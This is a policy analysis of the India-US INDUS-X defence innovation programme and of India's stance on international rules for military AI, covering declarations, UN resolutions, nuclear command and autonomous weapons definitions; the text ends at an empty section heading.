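# INDUS-X and India's Position on Responsible Military AI

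## INDUS-X and its work on artificial intelligence and autonomy

The India-U.S. Defense Acceleration Ecosystem (INDUS-X) is a programme that the Indian and American defence ministries launched on 21 June 2023 to connect start-ups, defence companies, investors and universities in the two countries. Its competitions have dealt with the sea and space. Some of the products associated with it use artificial intelligence (AI) or operate without a crew.

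The United States leads the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding 2023 text that India has not endorsed. The two governments still plan to develop military technology together, including AI, under an agreement that runs to 2035. This raises the question of which rules cover the resulting AI, and whether the partnership has written any of its own. The answer depends partly on what the partners are building.

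### How the programme works

INDUS-X grew out of the initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET), under which the US and Indian national security advisers promised in January 2023 to build an "Innovation Bridge" between defence start-ups. According to iDEX's *Fact Sheet* (2023), which dates from the day of the launch, the lead bodies are iDEX (Innovations for Defence Excellence), the Indian defence ministry's start-up programme, and the US Office of the Secretary of Defense. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, has run the competitions on the American side, though. It concluded an innovation agreement with iDEX in September 2024, according to its *3rd INDUS-X Summit Brings Together Defense Innovators at Stanford University* (2024).

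The programme relies on companies partly because an earlier effort between the two governments failed. *One Year of the INDUS-X* (Kumar and Bharadwaj, 2024) describes how the Defence Technology and Trade Initiative of 2012 tried to get them to co-develop weapons but stalled over technology-transfer restrictions and paperwork on both sides. Kumar, who was India's defence secretary from 2019 to 2022, supports the new programme. INDUS-X requires less of the two governments, which set problems, award prizes and host meetings, each paying from its own budget.

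A Senior Advisory Group oversees INDUS-X. It assesses progress and recommends changes, including to the export-control and procurement rules that slow cross-border work. It cannot make those changes itself, but the ministries may pass its recommendations on to existing trade talks. A separate Senior Leaders Forum brings in investors, executives and academics. INDUS-X also has a training series for start-ups, called Gurukul, and a consortium called INDUSWERX that looks for ways to open test ranges to companies from both countries. Kumar and Bharadwaj found after the first year that concrete action on testing and certification had yet to begin.

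Governments fund technology through the joint challenges, which start with a problem stated by a military user. iDEX's *Summary of INDUS-X Mutual Promotion of Advanced Collaborative Technologies (IMPACT) Challenges* describes one problem from the Indian Navy, on communicating with people and vessels underwater, and one from the Indian Coast Guard. iDEX and the Defense Innovation Unit then invite companies to apply, government experts judge the entries, and the winners use the prize money to adapt their products to the user's needs. Winners keep the technology they develop, unless a government restricts it on security grounds.

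Winning a prize does not guarantee a contract. NSIN (2024), the National Security Innovation Network within the Defense Innovation Unit, offered the first winners only "potential procurement opportunities". Under India's Make-II purchasing route, industry pays for the prototype, but Kumar and Bharadwaj complained that nobody had explained how the route would work for these winners. They asked what would happen if an Indian and an American winner split the development between them, or if the Indian product was worse than its American counterpart. They warned that without new purchasing rules, the challenges would be "merely coordinated announcements". The official accounts of the challenges report prizes but no purchases.

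### The joint challenges

The first round produced ten winners in February 2024, five from each country, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Fact Sheet* from that month, which also announced two more challenges on surveillance from space. A satellite-tracking contest followed in November 2024. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU Launches INDUS-X Challenge To Detect and Track Satellites in Contested Environments* (2024) describes it as the third challenge with iDEX, and NSIN's *Dual Horizons* (2025) covers the contest's final pitch event.

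| Challenge | Date | Winners | Prize money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undersea communications | Winners named February 2024 | American side: OceanComm, Sea-Gal Technologies, HydroNet | Share of $300,000 | NSIN |
| Maritime surveillance (oil spills) | Winners named February 2024 | American side: Pixxel, PierSight | Share of the same $300,000 | NSIN |
| Both subjects above, Indian side | Winners named February 2024 | AlKairos, Airbotix Technology, Prof. D. Saha and Prof. S. Ganguly, SAR Space, Zeus Numerix | $900,000 in total | U.S. Department of Defense |
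| Space-based surveillance (two challenges) | Announced February 2024 | No published result found | No published figure found | U.S. Department of Defense |
| Satellite tracking ("Dual Horizons") | Opened 14 November 2024; final pitches 27 February 2025 | Not in the official announcements | $150,000 | Defense Innovation Unit |

It is unclear what happened to the two space-surveillance challenges. The United States Institute of Peace's *INDUS-X at One* reported that applications for them had opened, but the Defense Innovation Unit's count does not include them, since its first two challenges were on undersea communications and oil spills. The ministries may have merged them into the satellite contest.

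These are small sums for defence work. The Indian winners received an average of $180,000 each, close to the maximum of 15 million rupees that Kumar and Bharadwaj report for an Indian prize. The American side paid an average of $60,000.

AI plays a minor part in the first round. The undersea challenge was for high-bandwidth communication, and OceanComm won with a modem that can stream live video through water. The modem is relevant to uncrewed vehicles because most underwater craft still need a cable to a crewed ship for remote control. Only HydroNet, which came third, advertised using AI, in the software that processes data inside its modem. In the oil-spill challenge, Pixxel uses satellite radar to find a spill, then estimates its material, thickness and volume and forecasts how it will develop. PierSight sells radar imaging with detection algorithms that can also help find illegal fishing.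 Software of this kind often relies on machine learning, though NSIN does not call it AI in its descriptions of the two companies.

The satellite contest had a more military purpose. It was for algorithms that could track low-orbit satellites over the U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's area in near real time, even as the satellites tried to evade detection. The Defense Innovation Unit had earlier spoken of finding and re-acquiring "adversary assets". Machine learning would be an obvious method here too, but companies could choose their own.

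The explicit work on AI is in the company partnerships that the Pentagon listed under INDUS-X in February 2024. Skydio, an American maker of AI-enabled drones, partnered with the Indian manufacturer Aeroarc. General Atomics, which builds the MQ-9B drone, is developing AI models with the Indian firm 114ai to process surveillance data. Liquid Robotics, a Boeing company, is working with Indian partners on an uncrewed surface vessel for maritime surveillance. INDUS-X may be only partly responsible for these deals, because Kumar and Bharadwaj date the one with 114ai to February 2023, four months before the programme existed.

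On this record, INDUS-X is not an AI weapons programme, since no challenge asked for a weapon or for software that chooses targets. The General Atomics project comes closest, because India is due to begin procuring 31 of the company's armed MQ-9B drones in 2029, at a cost of up to $4 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *India-U.S. Relations*. A model that sorts surveillance images can influence what a drone's crew notices and therefore what the crew decides to strike. The model is not itself a weapon, so rules written only for autonomous weapons could fail to cover it.

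### The autonomous systems alliance and the 2025 framework

Autonomy became a main focus of the partnership in February 2025, when President Donald Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi met in Washington and announced an Autonomous Systems Industry Alliance. Defense One's *Drones are the next chapter in US-India's defense partnership* (2025), citing the joint statement, reported that the alliance aims to increase production of AI-driven autonomous systems in the Indo-Pacific. Three months after the announcement, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that the two sides were discussing the production and fielding of such systems.

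Companies have gone further into this field than the INDUS-X challenges did. In *Don't Call it a Comeback*, a November 2025 newsletter, Lalwani names Shield AI, Anduril and Ultra Maritime as American firms working with Indian partners to co-produce autonomous drones and underwater vehicles, counter-drone systems, and sonar buoys. Lalwani advises SCSP, an American policy group, and argues openly for a closer partnership, so the piece is better evidence of what industry wants than of what either military has bought. Lalwani also writes that after the May 2025 conflict with Pakistan, Indian strategists wanted AI most urgently to link their air defences, and then to let one pilot direct many aircraft. Both applications are much closer to the use of force than an oil-spill detector is.

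Hegseth and his Indian counterpart, Rajnath Singh, signed the ten-year Framework for the U.S.-India Major Defense Partnership in Kuala Lumpur on 31 October 2025. According to the *Fact Sheet* (2025) from the U.S. Department of War (the Pentagon's secondary name since September 2025), the agreement calls for collaboration on AI and on "human-machine teaming", in which people and automated systems share a task. The two sides also plan to co-produce equipment for surveillance, air combat and munitions, among other fields, and to share information and facilities for testing and standardising equipment. The fact sheet lists AI as an area for cooperation but does not mention any obligations on how either country should test or use it.

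The framework replaced the 2023 industrial roadmap from which the first INDUS-X challenges took their subjects. But the fact sheet lists INDUS-X among the mechanisms that "will continue", with the task of helping private companies, investors and researchers find partners.

### Whether INDUS-X is still active

INDUS-X still exists officially, but activity under that name in late 2026 is unconfirmed. An article from the U.S. Embassy's magazine, reprinted in DNN24's *Operationalizing the U.S.-India Defense Partnership*, said in early 2026 that INDUS-X would continue. The Congressional Research Service wrote in May 2026 that it continues alongside a newer "innovation bridge" called INDUS Innovation. Trump and Modi had announced INDUS Innovation in February 2025, and Defense One described it as the follow-on to INDUS-X, with an emphasis on space and energy. The Congressional Research Service connects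 the talks on jet engines, armoured vehicles and Javelin anti-tank missiles with the newer programme, which suggests that attention has moved from start-up prizes to large production deals.

The programme's own pages show little recent activity. In November 2026 iDEX's *India-U.S. Defense Acceleration Ecosystem (INDUS-X)* page still listed the 2024 satellite contest as the latest challenge, with a note that upcoming events would be posted. In July 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit's page had no key documents newer than September 2024. A policy workshop called "Advancing INDUS-X" took place in New Delhi in November 2025, but SCSP organised it with the think tank Carnegie India.

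The official meetings of autumn 2026 do not settle the matter. Hegseth and Singh met in Cebu, in the Philippines, on 28 October to review the framework's first year. Singh spoke afterwards of progress in "military technology, information sharing, and co-production", according to *Rajnath Singh, Hegseth review progress of 10-year India-US defence pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026). The Pentagon's account, as summarised in *Hegseth and India's Rajnath Singh Mark One Year of Major Defense Partnership* (Newsroom America, 2026), mentions neither INDUS-X nor AI. Senior officers met in New Delhi on 17 and 18 November as the Military Cooperation Group. Their agenda included specialised defence technologies, cybersecurity, training, combat medicine and logistics, according to India New England News (2026), in *India, US Strengthen Military Cooperation With Focus on Cybersecurity and Advanced Technologies*.

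An American fact sheet on the year's cooperation followed within days. Citing it, Webindia123's *US, India deepen defence partnership with major military exercises, Javelin deal* (2026) reports that the September army exercise, Yudh Abhyas, included drones and autonomous systems, with 500 to 600 personnel from each country. The two armies are therefore already training with this technology, whatever the current status of INDUS-X. USIP had earlier noted that joint exercises served as field trials for INDUS-X candidates, but the Webindia123 article does not connect the drones at Yudh Abhyas with the programme.

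Politics may partly explain the quiet. Curtis, Martyn and Gupta (2026), in *Repairing the Breach*, found that defence ties largely withstood the 2025 dispute over American tariffs. But some Indian business leaders told them it was getting harder to engage the Indian government on private-sector defence cooperation with the United States. That difficulty would affect INDUS-X early because the programme depends on private companies.

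### The law of war and three kinds of norm

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to every weapon, with or without AI. The duty of distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Precaution requires commanders to check their targets and take feasible steps to spare civilians. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out these duties and requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons. Neither India nor the United States is a party to it, but the three duties bind both countries as customary law.

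Governments can set further rules for military AI through instruments such as treaties, political declarations and national policies. A treaty legally binds the states that join it, and a state that breaches it is legally responsible to the others. A political declaration creates no legal obligation, so a government that ignores one it endorsed risks criticism and some loss of trust. A national policy can bind a country's own forces and officials, but the government can change it alone and has no obligation to other states to follow it. If a declaration or policy repeats a duty from international humanitarian law, that duty remains legally binding.

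## Voluntary declarations on military AI and why India has stayed outside them

### The American declaration

The U.S. State Department first released the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* on 16 February 2023, at a summit in The Hague. That version required states to follow international humanitarian law when using AI in armed conflict. By November, the United States had widened the requirement to cover all military use of AI and all applicable international law.

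Governments began endorsing the text in large numbers that autumn. Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsers on 1 November, and within two weeks the U.S. State Department counted 45 besides the United States. Later that month, the Pentagon put the figure at 47 (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*). The total had reached 54 by March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), and the State Department listed 58 by that November.

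India is not on the State Department's November 2023 list of endorsers. About a dozen states joined over the following year, but nothing in India's later statements suggests that it was one of them. China is also absent from the list, as Wang reported in the *South China Morning Post*. Some web pages wrongly list China as an endorser, perhaps because it endorsed a different document at the same summit in The Hague.

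The declaration has ten measures on the development, deployment and use of "military AI capabilities". In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) explain that this phrase includes weapons, decision-support software, the processing of surveillance data and even payroll. Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped to develop the declaration. It would therefore�apply to a surveillance model like the one General Atomics is developing with 114ai. An American force using such a model would be politically committed to following the ten measures, but an Indian force would not.

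Several measures concern how a military builds its systems. Each system should have explicit, well-defined uses, and the country's defence personnel should be able to audit the system's data sources, design and documentation. Developers should minimise unintended bias. Testing should be rigorous and continue throughout a system's life. If a system keeps learning after deployment, the military should check, for example through monitoring, that its critical safety features have not degraded.

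Under other measures, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of "high-consequence applications", which include weapons. Operators and the commanders who approve a system's use need enough training to understand its limits and resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without thinking. States should take steps such as legal reviews to keep their use of AI lawful. They should also have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

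An endorsing state pledges to implement all this, make its commitment public and release "appropriate information" about its progress. It also agrees to keep meeting the other endorsers, refine the measures with them and promote them elsewhere. The first such meeting, in March 2024, had 161 participants from 60 countries and produced plans for three working groups, according to Akin Gump. But there is no outside inspection, and each government decides for itself how much information is appropriate. Because the text is not binding, endorsing it would have had little legal effect on India, although it would have given critics a published standard to judge India by.

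### The REAIM summits

The summit in The Hague was the first in the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) series, which the Netherlands and South Korea started. Companies, academics and civil society groups take part alongside governments. Each summit has produced a non-binding document that governments can choose to endorse.

Two Reuters reports disagree about whether China endorsed the first document, from the summit in The Hague. In *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*, Lee (2024) wrote from Seoul that China had endorsed the Hague document but not the new one. In *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Waldersee (2026) wrote that China was not among the endorsers at the two summits. Lee's account is more reliable because it treats the summits separately, while Waldersee covers both in one sentence.

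India's choices at those two summits are less well documented. Neither reporter names India as an endorser, and its later complaints about such initiatives make an endorsement unlikely. India's absence is certain only for the third document, the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), which lists its endorsers.

| Summit | Document | Endorsers | India | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
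| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 states | Not confirmed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 states | Not confirmed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of 85 states at the summit; 45 on the later Spanish list | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Support fell as the documents became more specific. The A Coruña text (REAIM, 2026) invites governments to write testing requirements into their procurement rules, keep audit trails, set up incident reporting and appoint a national official for responsible military AI. It also proposes that states share their methods for legal reviews and consider visits to each other's facilities, where national security allows. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some governments were uncomfortable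 endorsing more concrete policies. Others hesitated because of tensions between the United States and its European allies.

In the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), the Trump administration had already rejected all attempts by international bodies to "assert centralized control and global governance over AI". This position only partly explains the refusal at A Coruña, because REAIM is not a UN body, its documents impose no central control, and a few weeks later American diplomats said they welcomed engagement on military AI outside the UN. China likewise refused without rejecting the whole subject. It sent a delegation, whose head promoted "human-centered military artificial intelligence", according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

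### India's 2025 submission to the UN

India has set out its own principles in writing at the United Nations. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on military AI according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The resolution affirmed that international law applies at every stage of an AI system's life and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Thirty-one member states replied, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), and India was one of them.

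India's *UNSG Submission* has eleven short paragraphs. Its overlap with the American declaration is uneven:

| Subject | India's submission | Political Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Law | International humanitarian law applies fully, including distinction, proportionality and precaution | All military use must comply with applicable international law, and humanitarian law in particular |
| Human judgement | Human judgement and oversight are essential when forces use AI | Trained operators and commanders make judgements that fit the context |
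| Testing | No commitment to test; reliability and safety are among the principles of a national framework still in development | Rigorous testing and assurance throughout a system's life |
| Review | No commitment to legal or senior-level review | Steps such as legal reviews; senior oversight of high-consequence systems |
| Accountability | No explicit provision | A responsible human chain of command, and records that defence personnel can audit |

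India and the United States agree most closely on their existing legal obligations, where India is more specific because it names the three duties. They differ on procedure. The United States lists things a defence ministry should do, while India mostly lists principles. This comparison may overstate the real difference, since India's submission to the Secretary-General answered a broad question about opportunities and risks, and a government may test its weapons carefully without mentioning it there. But another country, or a company working with the Indian forces, could not learn from the submission what India expects of a system before it enters service.

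India has since said more about accountability. At UN talks in Geneva on 15 June 2026, its ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, said that responsibility for decisions on the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", NDTV reported. Singh also called for human judgement and oversight at every stage of a system's life cycle, which goes further than the 2025 wording about a system's use. India repeated the call for human oversight at the Security Council in November, according to News Today's *India calls for human oversight as AI reshapes modern warfare* (2026). As of October, it was still "developing" safeguards for defence AI, according to IANS's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026).

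India may also have objected on legal grounds to the A Coruña document, which calls on states to uphold human rights law alongside humanitarian law. This is an inference from its vote at the UN. In late 2025 India voted for a second General Assembly resolution on military AI, 80/58, but abstained on two of its paragraphs. In its explanation, India (2025) said that humanitarian law governs armed conflict and that it "does not accept obligations arising out of international human rights law" in such conflict. This objection cannot explain why India stayed out of the US-led Political Declaration, which does not mention human rights law.

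### India's stated reasons

India's submission mentions neither REAIM nor the American declaration. It sets general conditions for any rules on military AI, and Charanjeet Singh added another in Geneva. These conditions show what India wants from such rules, but they are a weaker argument for staying out of REAIM and the American declaration.

One of India's conditions is that rules should deal with "applications and use", not with the technology or its components. India fears that rules aimed at the technology would stigmatise it, when the same technology has civilian uses and might help armies obey the law. This would be a reasonable concern about a ban on some type of software or chip, but the Political Declaration bans nothing and also presents AI as a way to protect civilians. Some of its measures do apply to design and data, but it is hard for India to object to those because its own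 submission supports regulating the "development, deployment and use" of military AI. According to Bruun and colleagues, many of the governments that answered the Secretary-General also wanted rules based on use.

India's submission also says that nobody should restrict access to technology for development, and in Geneva its ambassador warned against rules that entrench existing technological divides. India has reason to worry because restrictions on technology transfer helped stall its earlier co-development effort with the United States. The Political Declaration contains no export restrictions, but it doesn't promise access either, which a government that cares about access could fairly call an omission.

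This complaint has less force against the A Coruña document, which proposes training and technology cooperation for developing countries and acknowledges "existing asymmetries" between states. Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Pakistan, the Philippines and Senegal all endorsed it, so these governments at least did not see it as a threat to their access. Neither text sets up a mechanism for turning voluntary standards into conditions for buying advanced equipment, though India might still fear that this will happen one day.

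The remaining reason is the growing number of forums. The ambassador told the Geneva meeting that parallel tracks carry a "real risk of fragmentation", with competing sets of rules, and that smaller initiatives should strengthen the established multilateral processes, not replace them. India is not alone in this concern, as Bruun and colleagues note that the Secretary-General's report also records the view that initiatives outside the UN could undermine more inclusive work. The existing texts already differ. For example, the Seoul blueprint included human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but neither the November 2023 version of the Political Declaration nor the A Coruña document has a nuclear measure.

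So far, though, REAIM seems to have helped the UN process. The Netherlands and South Korea, which founded the summits, also sponsored both General Assembly resolutions on military AI. Lee reported that South Korean officials had said in Seoul that they would use the blueprint to raise the subject at the UN. Resolution 80/58 led to the June 2026 talks in Geneva, which the same two countries convened with the UN disarmament office. India co-sponsored the session at which its ambassador warned of fragmentation.

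The UN route also has problems. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the United States did not attend the Geneva talks and that participants could not agree on any measures. Proposals ranged from information exchanges to a binding ban on AI in targeting, and Russia firmly opposed anything binding. India's preference for a forum that includes everyone is coherent, and a rule that China and Pakistan also accepted would be worth more to it than one that only American allies follow. Meanwhile, India has no comparable international commitment on testing or review.

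The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Waldersee that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" in which they want responsible limits but do not want to restrain themselves more than their adversaries do. This could describe India, which has two nuclear-armed rivals on its borders, but Pakistan faces a similar problem with India and still endorsed the A Coruña document. *India's Normative Stance on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Bharadwaj and Bhatt, 2024) notes that India plans to build autonomous systems for its own security needs. That would give it an interest in keeping its options open, although a non-binding text with no prohibitions would close off few of them. India comes nearest to stating a strategic motive when it asks that rules respect "national jurisdiction and competence" and reflect military reality.

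### A political declaration in a different forum

India does not object to political declarations in principle. Bharadwaj and Bhatt write that India supported one on lethal autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets without further human action. It wanted governments to build on eleven principles from talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on especially harmful weapons. India argued that a high-level declaration would lead countries to write national policies. Bharadwaj and Bhatt think the American declaration reflects the same view, but India did not join it.

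The most likely explanation is that India prefers to negotiate in the CCW's expert group, where it has more control over the text. The group works by consensus, so India can block wording it dislikes, and India chaired it in 2017 and 2018, while the group was developing the eleven principles. The Political Declaration came from the United States, so India would be joining a text written by others, although endorsers may refine the measures later. This explanation fits what India has said about fragmentation, but it is an inference, since India has not explained its choice in those terms.

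The Political Declaration is also broader than the CCW principles, which concern only autonomous weapons. It covers every military use of AI, and governments that endorse it are expected to publish information about how they implement it. A government could be willing to declare that humans remain responsible for autonomous weapons but not want to report on the software its armed forces use for intelligence or logistics.

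American policy has meanwhile moved away from the forums that India prefers. The United States voted for the 2024 UN resolution on military AI but against its 2025 successor, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States' *Explanation of vote* warned that the 2025 text could lead to a "global governance regime" and called American practice the "gold standard". Five countries voted against the 2025 resolution and 167 voted for it. India and the United States both stayed out of the A Coruña document, but India wants the UN at the centre of the discussion, while the United States wants the UN kept out of it.

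### Nuclear command

India's position is hardest to interpret on nuclear weapons. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that inform leaders and carry their orders to nuclear forces. It demands continued "human control and oversight" of these systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. The vote was 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, reports that India abstained, as did China and Pakistan. The other six nuclear-armed states, including the United States, voted against.

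India had explained its position in November, when the resolution was before the Assembly's disarmament committee. India (2025) said that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but gave three reasons for abstaining: the subject needs more discussion because states do not share an understanding of some of the concepts, AI could improve nuclear command systems, and a whole technology should not be stigmatised.

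These statements are compatible, because India's assurance is narrower than the resolution. India promises that a person will make the final decision, while the resolution covers the whole system around that person. If software mistook a satellite launch for an attack and a leader had ten minutes to respond, India's assurance alone would not prevent the leader from acting on the software's error. India's point about unclear concepts is fair, since "control" over a communications network could mean many things. Its argument about stigma is weaker, because the resolution itself acknowledges that AI could help with verification and monitoring, as Ballawar (2026) points out in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*.

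Ballawar, who formerly worked with India's foreign ministry, suggests that India may also have feared the resolution would place unequal obligations on states that, like India, have nuclear weapons but are outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This would fit India's record on disarmament, but India did not give this reason when it explained its vote. A simpler possibility is that no nuclear power wanted other countries setting terms for its command system. ORF, an Indian think tank, likewise sees the vote as a split between states with and without nuclear weapons.

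India repeated its assurance at the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026. On 4 December, at a conference reviewing the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty called on all nuclear-armed states to keep those weapons under human control, according to Lederer (2026), in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*. India and the other eight nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. Because the treaty would abolish their arsenals, India's absence is poor evidence of what it thinks about AI.

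## India's position on lethal autonomous weapons

### The expert group and its principles

India has been most specific about military AI in Geneva, where the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) discusses lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the CCW. All 128 parties to the CCW can take part, and the Red Cross and campaign groups contribute as observers. From 2024 to 2026 the group met for ten days a year under a Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch. He combined the governments' proposals into a "rolling text" and revised it as governments commented.

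In November 2023, the CCW's parties had asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The mandate left open whether the result would be a treaty, a political declaration or something else. Human Rights Watch (2024) pointed out that it did not commit anyone to negotiate.

The group's consensus rule, which lets any party block a text, also applies at full conferences of the parties. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that Russia disrupted one of these conferences on 16 November 2026 by blocking its agenda in a dispute over observers' rights. Human Rights Watch complains that a few major military powers have repeatedly used the rule to stop treaty negotiations from starting. Those powers cannot stop other states from acting elsewhere, and since 2023 supporters of a treaty have also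 taken the subject to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough.

The group's main achievement before 2026 was its list of eleven guiding principles, completed in 2019. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) credits India, a former chair, with an "instrumental" role. Under the principles, IHL applies fully to LAWS, and humans remain responsible because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Human involvement may take different forms at different stages of a weapon's life, depending on the weapon and the operational context. States should review new weapons for legality, assess the risks and keep the weapons from terrorists, without hampering peaceful uses of the technology. The last principle endorses the CCW as the forum for discussing LAWS because the convention balances military necessity against humanitarian concerns.

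India still relies on most of these points. Governments could agree on them partly because they do not define LAWS, ban anything or set a minimum role for humans.

### India's definition

India gave its own definition in a May 2025 working paper, *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, which treats lethality as a combination of design and effect. Two months earlier, India had explained to the group in its *Statements/Interventions during the First Session of GGE on LAWS* (2025) that a weapon should count only if its makers designed it to be able to kill and its users then use it in a way that does. This test is awkward for a government reviewing a weapon before deployment, because at that stage it can only judge the intended use.

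India's definition of autonomy is just as narrow. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot act without a person's approval, "on the loop" if a person supervises it and can step in, and "out of the loop" if neither is true. India considers a weapon fully autonomous only if the human is out of the loop while it identifies, selects and engages a target. In March it told the group that human involvement in even one of these three functions would take a weapon outside the instrument.

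India would also exclude uncrewed vehicles, as well as weapons "already in use" with a human in or on the loop. It wants to regulate only LAWS designed for use against humans, arguing that the legal and ethical problem is delegating life-and-death decisions to machines.

For the weapons that remain, India supports one prohibition, on the use of fully autonomous LAWS that cannot comply with IHL. This adds little, since IHL already forbids using such weapons. It also leaves states free to develop or buy them. The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) went further and told states not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer them, except in small numbers for training and countermeasures.

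India objects to rules on development because it sees IHL as governing conduct in armed conflict. It warned that applying IHL to design would create legal uncertainty and hold back research. But India also accepts that existing international law covers a weapon's whole life cycle, including its design, so its objection is to new rules on development.

India wants "appropriate regulations" for "all other LAWS", but it is unclear which weapons that phrase covers. They could be fully autonomous weapons that can comply with the law. In March, though, India described them as weapons with "elements or characteristics of autonomy", which sounds like the partly autonomous systems that its definition leaves out.

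Each government would implement the regulations through its own national policies. India also lists safeguards, such as fail-safe mechanisms, automatic deactivation, testing and certification, training for operators and commanders, and periodic technical checks. This list is more detailed than India's general submission on military AI. But the safeguards are voluntary, and in March India asked the group to replace "should" with "are encouraged to" in the section on reducing risks.

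### Three test cases

The table shows how these choices affect particular weapons by comparing India's paper with the December 2025 rolling text and the position that the International Committee of the Red Cross adopted in 2021. The Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to limit the rest, including their targets, area and duration of use. It also wants humans to supervise those weapons and be able to switch them off in time.

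The first weapon in the table is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then crashes into it.

| Weapon | India's paper | Rolling text | Red Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition that attacks unless its operator aborts | Probably outside, because a human is on the loop | Probably covered, because it can complete an attack without intervention | Covered; banned if it targets people, otherwise limited |
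| Armed drone that picks its own target after losing its link | Unclear: no human is in the loop, but it is an uncrewed vehicle | Covered; unlawful to use if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects | Covered; banned if it targets people or is unpredictable, and otherwise hard to reconcile with human supervision |
| System that attacks only radars | Outside, because its makers did not design it for use against humans | Covered; a weapon that destroys objects can still be a LAWS | Covered; limited, not banned |

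India's answer on the loitering munition depends on what India means by "already in use". If the phrase limits the exclusion to weapons now in use, the exclusion would not cover a new munition of the same kind. That munition might still fall outside the definition of full autonomy, as India's March statement suggests. India also does not explain how much time or information an operator needs to count as being on the loop, and an operator with three seconds and no picture of the target can still technically abort an attack.

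Drones are the hardest case to classify. In March, India cited them as examples of systems with some autonomy but not enough to count as LAWS. On that reading, a drone that finds and attacks people by itself would still count. But the May paper excludes uncrewed vehicles in a separate sentence with no conditions, so a government could cite it to exempt any drone. The difference matters because drones may need to operate without a link to their operators wherever an enemy jams communications.

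Radars often have human operators, so a weapon that attacks radars may also kill people. India's wording suggests that the intended target determines whether the rules apply. If so, the operators' deaths would not bring the weapon under the rules. The Red Cross also treats attacks on objects as less serious than attacks on people, but it would still limit where and for how long such a weapon could operate.

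### "Judgement" and "control"

The rolling text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over LAWS. In March 2025, India asked the group to delete "human control" throughout and keep only "judgement". It argued that both terms are subjective, that states had not agreed on human control, and that judgement is broader and already includes control. It added that control is possible through software.

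The choice between "judgement" and "control" affects when a human has to be involved. If a commander approves a drone's target types, search area and flight time, and the drone destroys a vehicle two hours later, the commander exercised judgement before the launch. Whether anyone had control during the strike depends on whether a person could still have stopped it.

India softened its position that September. In a statement on the chair's text, India (2025) said it was "not entirely opposed" to the combined phrase but wanted a common interpretation first. It noted that the group had agreed to "human judgement" in 2019 and "control" in 2023, without linking them. In India's reading, the phrase does not require continuous human involvement, and decisions during design, programming and mission planning should satisfy it. India also asked which factors make up the "context", such as the complexity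 of the environment or the type of target. The question is reasonable because a standard that varies with context gives little guidance until states know what to consider.

The rolling text did not require continuous control either. It listed measures such as limiting the area and duration of an operation, and it allowed self-destruct mechanisms as an alternative to timely deactivation by a human. The remaining disagreement was over whether decisions made before a mission could be enough on their own.

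If a programmer's decision can fulfil the duty of human judgement, as India holds, other states need some assurance about how programmers make those decisions. But India opposes new rules on design and development and wants testing to remain voluntary.

The group later chose a different phrase. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, records American diplomats describing the agreed concepts as "control and human judgment". Because "human" comes after "control", a government could argue that software may exercise the control, as India had suggested. It is unclear who proposed the new word order. India is not alone in its reading. Türkiye said the phrase should not require constant, direct human control, according to a United Nations transcript of the group's closing day.

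### The objection that little would remain to regulate

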